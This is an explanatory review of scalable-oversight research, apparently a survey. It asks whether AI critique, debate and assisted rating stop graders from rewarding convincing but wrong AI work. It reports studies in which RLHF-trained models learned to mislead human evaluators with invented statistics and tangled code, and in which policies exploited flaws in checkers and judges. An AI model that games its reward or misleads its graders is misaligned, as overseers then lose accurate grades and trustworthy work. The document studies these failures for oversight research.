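# Debate and AI critique as aids to grading: do they stop convincing but wrong work from being rewarded?

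## How convincing but wrong work earns reward

Debate and AI critique help a grader assess an AI model's work when the grader cannot easily check it alone. In critique, a second model points out flaws in the work, while in debate, two models argue against each other before the grader. Both belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise more capable systems. The grades matter because developers use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The model being trained is called the policy, and the person or model whose verdict sets the reward is called the judge.

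In an invented example, a medical paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in one subgroup of patients, and that the effect across the whole sample could have been chance. The policy's summary is clear and gets the dose and sample size right, but it concludes without qualification that the drug lowers blood pressure. A judge with three minutes gives it high marks, and might give lower marks to a faithful summary that is hedged and a little dull. The difference between how good the work looks to its grader and how good it is can be called the appearance–substance gap.

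*LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers trust research summaries, cites earlier findings that model-written summaries sometimes overstate results, and warns that readers may take the overstatement as faithful to the source. In *O-Researcher* (2026), a report-writing system's quality reward came from an AI judge that scored comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. A report that misstates its sources can score well on all four. In one case from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three AI judges credited the worse of two reports for its recent citations and concrete benchmark numbers, but the scoring guide gave most weight to an explanation that appeared only in the better report.

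### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a set of outputs. Developers train a reward model to imitate those ratings, and then train the policy, the model that does the work, to score well with the reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model as the rater. In both methods, whether the work is true affects the reward only by affecting the rater's opinion of it. A true summary and a false one earn the same reward if they leave the rater with the same opinion.

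Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses an automatic check, in which a program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the submitted code against tests. No such check exists for most research summaries. The checks also make mistakes, though often in a different direction from judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI judge on the same set rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. The survey found exceptions on both sides, but AI judges mostly lean towards accepting wrong answers, which is the error that allows convincing but wrong work to earn reward.

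### An early demonstration, and a dispute about it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models this way and showed people the results. They used two tasks with known answers. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words); the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed every official test.

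The reading task used two versions of the reward model. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments from the same test, and the other on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a site where users pick the better of two replies. For programming, Wen and colleagues first watched their evaluators work and saw that they mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests.

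Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per reading question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Correct verdicts earned higher pay. The false-positive rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Set-up | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
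| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three, but training changed the model's wrong work. On the reading task, the model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs had more tangled control flow and fewer helper functions, so evaluators fell back on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Laziness does not explain the evaluators' mistakes, since those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong work misled people far less often.

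Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute how much of this carries over to ordinary RLHF. They found in the code that training had cut the reading passages to about 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88 percent of questions could not be answered from the shortened passages. The reward model was not given the passage. When they reran the original set-up, each trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 percent of its answers. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking (raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned) disappeared.

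The researchers reran only the reading task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. Other causes could also explain part of their results. When they put the missing text back into the list of faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The same concern applies less strongly to the programming result, because training cut off roughly 30 percent of the problem statements.

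Wen and colleagues replied in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage on purpose to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some force because many real raters are in that position, but it is much more unusual for the policy to lack the relevant text too. The human measurements are still evidence that training against a judge who cannot check the work can produce work that fools people. They are poor evidence of how often, or how strongly, this happens when the policy has what it needs to answer. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

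*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate supporting evidence. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80 percent, a 48 percent increase over the baseline. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements) also became more frequent on a marketplace benchmark.

### The reward edge

Much of the dispute comes down to what an honest attempt could have earned. Suppose the judge's verdict pays 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and define four probabilities:

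- p: an honest attempt succeeds.
- t: the judge accepts correct work.
- f: the judge accepts an honest failure.
- g: the judge accepts work built to convince.

An honest attempt then earns p·t + (1 − p)·f on average, and the reward edge of aiming to convince is

edge = g − [p·t + (1 − p)·f].

If the edge is positive, training favours aiming to convince, even if the policy intends nothing. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting mathematics resembles natural selection, in that kinds of attempt that earn more than average become more common and the rest become less common.

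Aiming to convince earns more reward than an honest attempt only if it finds errors that the judge makes systematically, which is why g is separate from f. If the judge's errors were random, convincing wrong work would be accepted no more often than other wrong work. Then g = f, and the edge reduces to −p(t − f), which is negative if the judge accepts correct work more often than wrong work and honest attempts sometimes succeed. In Rad and colleagues' model, too, the sign of t − f determines the direction of learning when errors are random, and noise mainly changes the speed.

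Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker. One version accepted any output containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended training with 0.6 percent of answers right, compared with 85.6 percent with the clean checker. A version that accepted any output containing "Certainly" did less damage, because the policy could open with that word and still do the sum. Random errors of moderate size only delayed learning. The experiment used small models and artificial triggers, so it establishes the mechanism but doesn't estimate how common it is.

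The formula also fits the reading experiment. A reward model without the passage can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so t is close to f and the edge is roughly g − f. Any style of argument that raises acceptance then earns more reward, whether or not the answer is right. When the passage is restored, the gap between t and f can widen, and p can rise too.

The numbers in this table are invented, with p = 0.5 throughout. The fifth column is the judge's accuracy on honest attempts, and the last is (g − f)/(t − f), the success rate above which honest work earns more reward.

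| Judge (invented) | t | f | g | Accuracy on honest attempts | Edge | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.67 |
| Good critic | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.825 | −0.075 | 0.38 |
| Critic that also sinks correct work | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.63 |
| Critic that catches only honest failures | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 | 0.75 |

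Without help, an honest attempt earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, while convincing but wrong work earns 0.70. The good critic lowers the reward for honest work a little and for convincing but wrong work a lot, so the wrong work now earns less than an honest attempt. The third critic exposes convincing but wrong work just as well, but it also persuades the judge to reject correct work, which removes most of the gain. A grading aid therefore has to reduce false positives while preserving the reward for honest work.

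In the last row, the judge is the most accurate of the four on honest attempts, yet the edge is twice what it was with no aid. The critic catches plain mistakes but misses polished ones, so honest attempts earn less reward relative to work built to convince. Catching honest failures is still useful because it teaches a policy that is trying to do the task to do it better, but it does nothing against work built to convince.

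The difficulty of the problems also matters. If honest attempts succeed only one time in five, an edge of +0.12 remains even with the good critic. An aid that is good enough on moderately hard problems can fail on very hard ones, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Critique, debate, consultancy and assisted rating

A critic is a model, possibly a copy of the policy, that comments on the policy's work for the judge. For the blood-pressure summary, a useful critique would quote the sentence in which the paper reports the result for the whole sample, so the judge can check one line instead of reading the article. Critique is meant to lower g, but critics can also report flaws that do not exist, which lowers t.

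In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a form of debate in which a generator writes a solution and a critic argues against it. If the solution earns r, the critic earns 1 − r. They trace the idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues. This reward gives the critic a reason to look for real errors, and the same reason to attack a correct solution if the judge will believe the attack. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a softer form, proposer–critic debate, in which the critic may agree with the answer.

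In consultancy, the one-sided comparison to debate, a single model argues for an answer and nobody replies. In some experiments the researchers assigned the answer, so the consultant sometimes had to defend one it would not have given, which could make consultancy look worse than it is. In open consultancy the model argues for its own answer. Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy as their baseline because the proposer's side is then the same as in debate, and debate adds only the critic.

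In assisted rating, a person decides the grade with help from an AI assistant, which can explain a passage, look up a source or suggest a grade. Researchers often test this through "sandwiching", in which raters use a model to attempt a task that experts can do but the raters can't do alone. The researchers then compare the raters' answers with the experts' to measure how much the model helped. The rater might not have time to read the whole paper, while the assistant can, which makes the assistant valuable but also hard to overrule.

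### Better grades and better work

Judge accuracy is how often a judge's verdicts match the answer key. Researchers can measure it on a fixed set of answers to see whether the aid improves grading. To see whether a model trained on those grades does better work, they have to run the training and measure policy accuracy, which is how often the trained model is right.

A judge's accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of the policy it trains. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which judges at or below 81 percent accuracy left a policy worse than when it started, while judges at or above 92 percent improved it. But in another study, a verifier far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. A third found that a checklist judge trained better policies than specialised reward models that had beaten it on a test of judging. Part of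 the reason is that the answers being judged change during training. One AI verifier correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one.

Elasky and colleagues measured judge accuracy and split the errors by kind. They treat false positives as worse because these reward the policy for bad reasoning, whereas a false negative can "only withhold reward from good answers". The example of the invented critic in the table's third row suggests that "only" understates the harm, because when a convincing alternative is available, withholding reward from good answers is enough to make the alternative earn more reward. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge and policy together through training, and found that an unaided AI judge got worse as the policy learned to exploit it. They could measure this because their mathematics problems had an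 answer key, which they kept out of the debate training. A developer who had such a key would normally train on it directly and not need debate.

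## Critique models that help people grade summaries and code

A critic can help a human rater because checking a complaint is often easier than finding the flaw. OpenAI researchers tested this idea in two early experiments, one with summaries and one with code. In both, raters found more flaws with a critic than without one, but neither team trained a policy on the assisted grades.

### Summaries, 2022

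Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, chose the task of reading a passage and summarising one aspect of it, which takes a person up to about ten minutes. Paid raters wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. The researchers trained a model on these, had raters critique its summaries, and later had raters mark model-written critiques as helpful or unhelpful. One critique, for example, corrected a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. The final models learned by imitating all this human work, without reinforcement learning. Each model learned both to summarise and to criticise, so any information it could use in its summaries should also have been available for its critiques.

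In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. The model wrote one set of summaries, and a person wrote two more, one honestly and one with a flaw deliberately hidden in each summary.

Raters with the critic found about 50 percent more flaws than unaided raters in about the same time. On the model's own summaries, unaided raters found something to criticise 54 percent of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Raters with the critic found something to criticise 78 percent of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9. Many of the extra critiques concerned minor omissions, though raters also found more serious problems. Raters edited only 15.3 percent of the critiques they adopted.

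Raters might list more flaws with a critic's help only because they accept bad critiques. Saunders and colleagues could check this with the misleading summaries, because the people who wrote them knew which flaw they had hidden. Raters found the hidden flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with the critic. The writers judged 73 percent of the unaided raters' critiques valid, against 71 percent with the critic, so in their opinion the extra critiques were about as sound as the others.

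These misleading summaries are the closest the experiment comes to testing work designed to convince. If a judge accepted a summary whenever the rater missed its hidden flaw, critiques would lower the false-positive rate from 73 to 55 percent, so such work would still earn reward more than half the time. The writers also could not learn which flaws the critic missed, as a policy would over thousands of attempts.

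Saunders and colleagues repeated some of the measurements on five models of different capability. Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Raters found nothing to criticise in over 30 percent of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15 percent of the worst models'. But stronger models were also better at criticising their own summaries, and this ability improved faster than the summaries became harder to fault. If that pattern held in general, a copy of the model being trained would remain a useful critic as that model improved, but the researchers saw no strong reason to expect this. Results on their artificial tasks were less clear, and they did not know whether the pattern would survive reinforcement learning of both the summariser and the critic. People's critiques were still substantially more helpful than the best model's.

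### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

A critic can only help a rater with flaws that it puts into words. To find out how much a model leaves out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities, using the quality of the resulting summaries as a common scale:

- Generation (G): the average quality of a single summary from the model.
- Discrimination (D): the model writes two summaries and scores each for whether it contains flaws. D is the quality of the one with the better score.
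- Critique (C): the model writes two summaries and a critique of each, and a person judges how valid and severe each critique is. C is the quality of the summary with the less damaging critique.

If D is higher than C, the model's scores contain information about quality that its critiques leave out. On summaries, D was higher than C by roughly the same amount at every model size.

The artificial tasks gave mixed results. D was also higher on a logic puzzle in which the model had to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions held. C was higher on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions, partly because a person or program checks each critique before it counts, and the discriminator gets no such help. D could also be inflated, because a discriminator might recognise a careless writer's style without noticing any particular mistake. So the gap on summaries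 suggests that the models detected flaws they did not describe, but its size is hard to interpret.

The comparison between generation (G) and critique (C) also matters for training. Suppose a policy can write both a faithful summary of the blood-pressure paper and an overstated one, but its critic flags only a clumsy sentence in the overstated version. The rater then has little reason to prefer the faithful summary. Saunders and colleagues argue that training against such critiques would produce work that looks good to people without being good. They suggest improving critique until it is at least as strong as generation.

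The discriminator's score could be used as the reward without any critiques, but the discriminator learns from human labels, including mistaken ones. If nobody knows about a common security hole, raters will label the affected programs as safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels will learn to approve them. A critic might still describe the hole in a way that a person can verify. Saunders and colleagues give this as a reason to expect that critics could sometimes do better than discriminators, although they did not demonstrate it.

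In the researchers' own test of honest against misleading summaries, however, using critiques worked less well than scoring the summaries directly. The model had to pick the honest summary from each pair, either by scoring each summary for flaws or by rating how helpful its best critique of each one was. Generating more critiques improved the second method, but it levelled off below the first. The test used no human judge, and the researchers suspected that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over serious flaws.

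More recent models can give good verdicts on answers they could not have produced. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compared eight models' verdicts with those of a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. They agreed 88 to 96 percent of the time, while the share of the models' own answers that GPT-5.4 considered correct ranged from 16 to 99 percent. The weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered 15.7 percent of questions correctly but agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.3 percent of critiques. This supports the idea that judging is easier than answering, but agreement with another model is an imperfect measure of truth, and a single agreement rate does not separate missed flaws from invented ones.

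### Bugs planted in code, 2024

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-based critic called CriticGPT. It reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. In one example, the task is to write a function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's path begins with that name, so it would also allow a file in "/safedir-old". CriticGPT quoted the check and explained that files in similarly named directories could pass it.

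To train the critic, McAleese and colleagues needed people to compare critiques, which is hard when nobody is sure what is wrong with the code. They therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

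The critic can therefore also earn reward for convincing but wrong work, such as a false complaint that the contractor believes. The planted bug limits this problem because the contractor knows at least one real flaw and can check whether the critique mentions it. The contractor has to judge the rest of the critique unaided. When the researchers trained critics without planted bugs, the results were much worse. They suspected that contractors' disagreement about which critique was better had weakened the reward model.

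The human reviewers in the comparison came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review and could run the code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. Contractors who did not know the source of a critique preferred the models' critiques more than 80 percent of the time. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know a particular software library. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could outperform the models, so the result applies to the raters a developer employs rather than to the limit of human ability.

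Planted bugs may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own, so the researchers also tested code in which an earlier rater had found a clear problem. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of these comparisons. The smaller advantage is unsurprising because these bugs were easier for people to find. Since a rater had already caught them, this set leaves out the mistakes of most interest here, those that fooled a rater and earned a high score.

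Another experiment used examples closer to those mistakes. CriticGPT reviewed a large set of ChatGPT training examples, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time.

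The comparison probably overstates how much the critic improved people's judgement. The 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and those would contain more flaws than average even if the critiques didn't help contractors find them. Some contractors may also have believed false complaints. Still, the researchers confirmed hundreds of errors in data that human raters had approved, on tasks very different from those used to train the critic.

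The CriticGPT work also suggests that writing a critique can bring out knowledge that a discriminator's yes-or-no score misses. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to recognise code with planted bugs. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54 percent of the time. Closing the gap between discrimination (D) and critique (C) therefore would not guarantee that a critic describes everything it could.

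### Real flaws and invented ones

McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more comments was more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to contain an invented one. In the "/safedir" example, CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, and exaggerated how much that mattered. Researchers describe this trade-off using precision, the share of a critic's complaints that are true, and recall, the share of real flaws that it finds.

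Rather than train a new critic for each balance, the researchers adjusted it when the critic was in use. Their search procedure forces the model to start a comment by quoting part of the answer. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another quotation from each. After four rounds, the procedure has produced 28 candidate critiques and selects the one with the highest value of

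reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. The study used four settings, which produced critiques with between two and five quoted passages on average. Without the search, CriticGPT made fewer but more accurate comments, and it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring errors.

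Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique helped mainly by removing bad complaints. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of the unaided people.

In grading, real flaws in convincing but wrong work reduce false positives, while invented flaws in correct work add false negatives. Suppose one more comment in every critique lowers the acceptance rate of convincing wrong work by Δg, of correct work by Δt, and of honest failures by Δf. With p again the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, the extra comment reduces the reward edge only if

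Δg > p·Δt + (1 − p)·Δf.

With hypothetical values of 3, 4 and 2 points, the condition becomes 3 > 4p + 2(1 − p), which holds when p is below 0.5. On problems that the policy usually solves, the same extra comment makes convincing wrong work more attractive, because invented flaws take more reward away from honest attempts. A developer would therefore want different critique lengths for easy and hard problems, and need to know how raters respond to each.

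McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for RLHF, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each one, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Even measuring how often a critic invents flaws and how often it misses them takes a lot of human work. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of AI judges' comments on models carrying out long tasks, people checked whether the reported errors were real. To save effort, they reviewed only runs in which a judge had reported at least one error. This measures invented flaws, but not the flaws that judges missed in runs where they reported none.

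### Critics trained by reinforcement learning

When code can be run against tests, a critic's reward can be based on the test results instead of anyone's opinion of the critique. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a critic comment on code written by another model, which then revised the code. They rewarded the critic if the revised code passed the tests, and they trained only the critic. It first learned to imitate critiques written with access to test results, then trained by reinforcement learning without seeing those results itself.

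The table shows one round of revision on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. Before any criticism, the model solved 7.88 percent of them. The two middle columns give percentage points of all problems, since the totals only add up that way. The last column divides the losses by the original 7.88 percent.

| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Share of right answers lost |
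|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coding model itself | 8.36% | 2.30 | 1.82 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85 | 2.06 | 26% |
| Critic after imitation only | 8.36% | 3.52 | 3.03 | 38% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11% |

The critic trained with reinforcement learning fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o and broke fewer than half as many. Training by imitation had made the critic better than the untrained model at telling passing programs from failing ones, but revisions based on its critiques solved no more problems. A developer who tested only whether the critic's verdicts were right would have missed this lack of improvement. *Critique-RL* (2025) addresses the same difficulty with two stages of reinforcement learning, intended to improve both the critic's verdicts and the usefulness of its feedback.

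Criticism did more harm on easy problems. Before any criticism, the model solved 77.83 percent of a set of basic programming tasks. After five rounds of criticism from GPT-4o it solved 74.60 percent, because the revisions fixed its programs for 4.34 percent of the tasks and broke them for 7.57 percent. Five rounds with the reinforcement-learning critic raised the score slightly, to 78.68 percent. This fits the condition above, since revisions that respond to invented flaws can break more programs when most are already correct.

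A model can also learn to handle criticism better. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions and then respond to a standard message that challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses agreement. The message contains no information about the right answer. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, -0.1 for staying wrong and -1 for abandoning a right answer.

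Before this training, the larger of the two models changed 2.78 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 2.68 percent from right to wrong, so the criticism had almost no net effect. Rewarding only the final answer raised these figures to 3.89 and 3.72 percent. The full method raised corrections to 13.54 percent, but it also raised right-to-wrong changes to 4.58 percent, about one in ten of the answers that had been right. Much of that harm came from a final component that determines the answer after the exchange. Without it, 8.11 percent of answers went from wrong to right and 1.68 percent from right to wrong.

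Neither of these training studies used human graders, and the second didn't train a critic. They are still relevant to assisted grading because a judge who reads a critique also has to decide whether to change a verdict. Overall accuracy can rise even while the judge wrongly rejects more correct answers. Xie and colleagues' reward protects against this because when a critique leads to a revision that breaks correct code, the revised code fails the tests. Research summaries have no such tests, so the critic's reward would again depend on someone's opinion.

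### Do assisted grades remove the reward edge?

Finding more flaws helps training only if it makes the grades more accurate. Saunders and colleagues first tested this more directly by having raters compare two summaries, as raters often do in RLHF. They used the combined verdict of five unaided people as the standard. Critiques written by people improved a single rater's accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The team then switched to having raters list flaws, where the effect was easier to measure. Their better-known result therefore comes from a task in which raters listed flaws rather than choosing the better summary.

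McAleese and colleagues also got a disappointing result with competition programming problems. They paired a program that passed all the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors twenty minutes to identify the correct one without running either. Critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspected an imbalance in computing effort, since they had sampled many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but had generated only one critique for each program. Reinforcement learning creates a similar imbalance because a policy makes many attempts at each task, so this negative result, though reported in an appendix, is relevant to the reward edge.

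Lowering the grades of bad work is also not enough if the grades of good work fall as much. In the summary experiment, the share of the model's summaries that raters did not criticize fell from 46 to 22 percent when they had the critic. Many of the new complaints were minor, so a judge who accepted only summaries without criticism would reject sound ones for small omissions. Weighing complaints by severity would do less harm, but it would also let through a policy if the critic described its serious flaws as small.

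A critic that several raters share can also give them all the same mistaken view. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a small feasibility study, four people rated a conference paper with the help of a language model's review, which did not include a rating. Sharing a critique may reduce noise, but where the critique is wrong, every rater is likely to be wrong in the same direction, and a policy can exploit that kind of error. McAleese and colleagues likewise doubt their own assumption that catching more bugs will lead to a better policy, because critics may introduce "new consistent biases" into the grades.

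Raters also have to notice when the critic is wrong, and researchers can test this by planting mistakes in the AI's output. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos alone and then again after seeing an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts to verify the scores but didn't tell them that any had been changed. A similar test using critiques that report invented flaws would measure how many of those flaws affect the grades.

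Neither OpenAI team trained a policy on assisted grades to see what it would learn. Saunders and colleagues list this as a possible next step. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without the critic, but that this would be too expensive. The closest substitute is an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the model wrote several summaries and a person's view of the critiques decided which one to keep. Choosing from four summaries gave better results than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have been worse than from four. The results were noisy, and selecting the best of eight puts far less pressure on a judge than reinforcement learning does.

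A policy trained on assisted raters' grades could also learn which errors the critic tends to miss. McAleese and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning had taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. They tested mostly short programs and did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point to and explain. If raters relied on CriticGPT, a policy could get more reward by making these kinds of mistakes, even though the raters would catch more bugs overall.

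## Debates judged without training: hidden texts, code and logic puzzles

In a debate, each side can point out the other's mistakes to the judge, a check that is missing when a rater reads a critique on its own. Researchers have mostly tested debate by prompting existing models to argue, showing the transcript to a person or a weaker model, and counting how often that judge picks the right answer. They have rarely trained the debaters on the verdicts, so most of these experiments measure how well a judge grades after reading a debate, and give only indirect evidence of what a model would learn from those grades.

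### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Many of the experiments use QuALITY, the reading test from the dispute about whether RLHF teaches models to mislead. In the usual version, two debaters read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees the question, both answers and the arguments, but not the story, so the debaters know more than the judge, as a capable model might know more than its grader. The answer key shows which debater was right.

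Parrish and colleagues ran the first two experiments in 2022 with human debaters and human judges, one with a single turn of argument and one with two. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Elasky and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage.

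Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, also used human debaters, but let the judge read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues attributed the difference from the earlier null results to longer, more flexible and more interactive debates. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges in the 2023 study started with no strong opinion about the answer, whereas *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats a judge's earlier beliefs as something researchers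 have to measure.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit with model debaters. They chose hard questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, and assigned one debater the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers instructed the judge to trust only those. A consultant argued for the right answer in half of the sessions and had 300 words per round, to match the two debaters' combined length.

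| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

These accuracies come from the most persuasive debaters and consultants. Each was a GPT-4-Turbo model that wrote sixteen versions of every speech, and a second model chose the version most likely to persuade the judge. Choosing speeches this way is a mild version of the pressure that training would apply, so Khan and colleagues examined how increasing it affected the judge.

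Twenty debaters competed in a tournament, and each received an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. If one debater's rating is d points higher, its expected chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 400 points means about ten wins in eleven. Models won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as their ratings rose. More persuasive debaters therefore made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate, because selecting speeches in the same way helped consultants with a wrong answer more than those with a right one.

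Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by training the debaters. They taught a small model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate transcripts from the two previous studies, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate to its end from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's answer.

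Arnesen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, which they had fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies. They did this because the ordinary version agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time, even before they had trained the consultant, and an easily persuaded judge would have made consultancy look worse. They criticize the previous study on similar grounds, because its judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time.

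Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants convinced the judge 50 percent of the time after training, up from 36 percent, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story than before training. For the trained consultants, 98 percent of the material quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

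Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to a different judge, GPT-4o. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one particular judge, a small case of reward hacking. But the researchers trained both groups to defend assigned answers, so the experiment is evidence about what kind of arguing debate rewards and doesn't test whether a model would learn to choose right answers.

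### What the hidden text contributes

Debaters can easily help a judge who cannot see the story by quoting it. If one debater leaves out an inconvenient line, the other can supply it, and the quotation tool confirms that the line is real. The judge may then settle the question by reading that line, without following a difficult argument. The debater with the right answer will usually have more such lines to quote.

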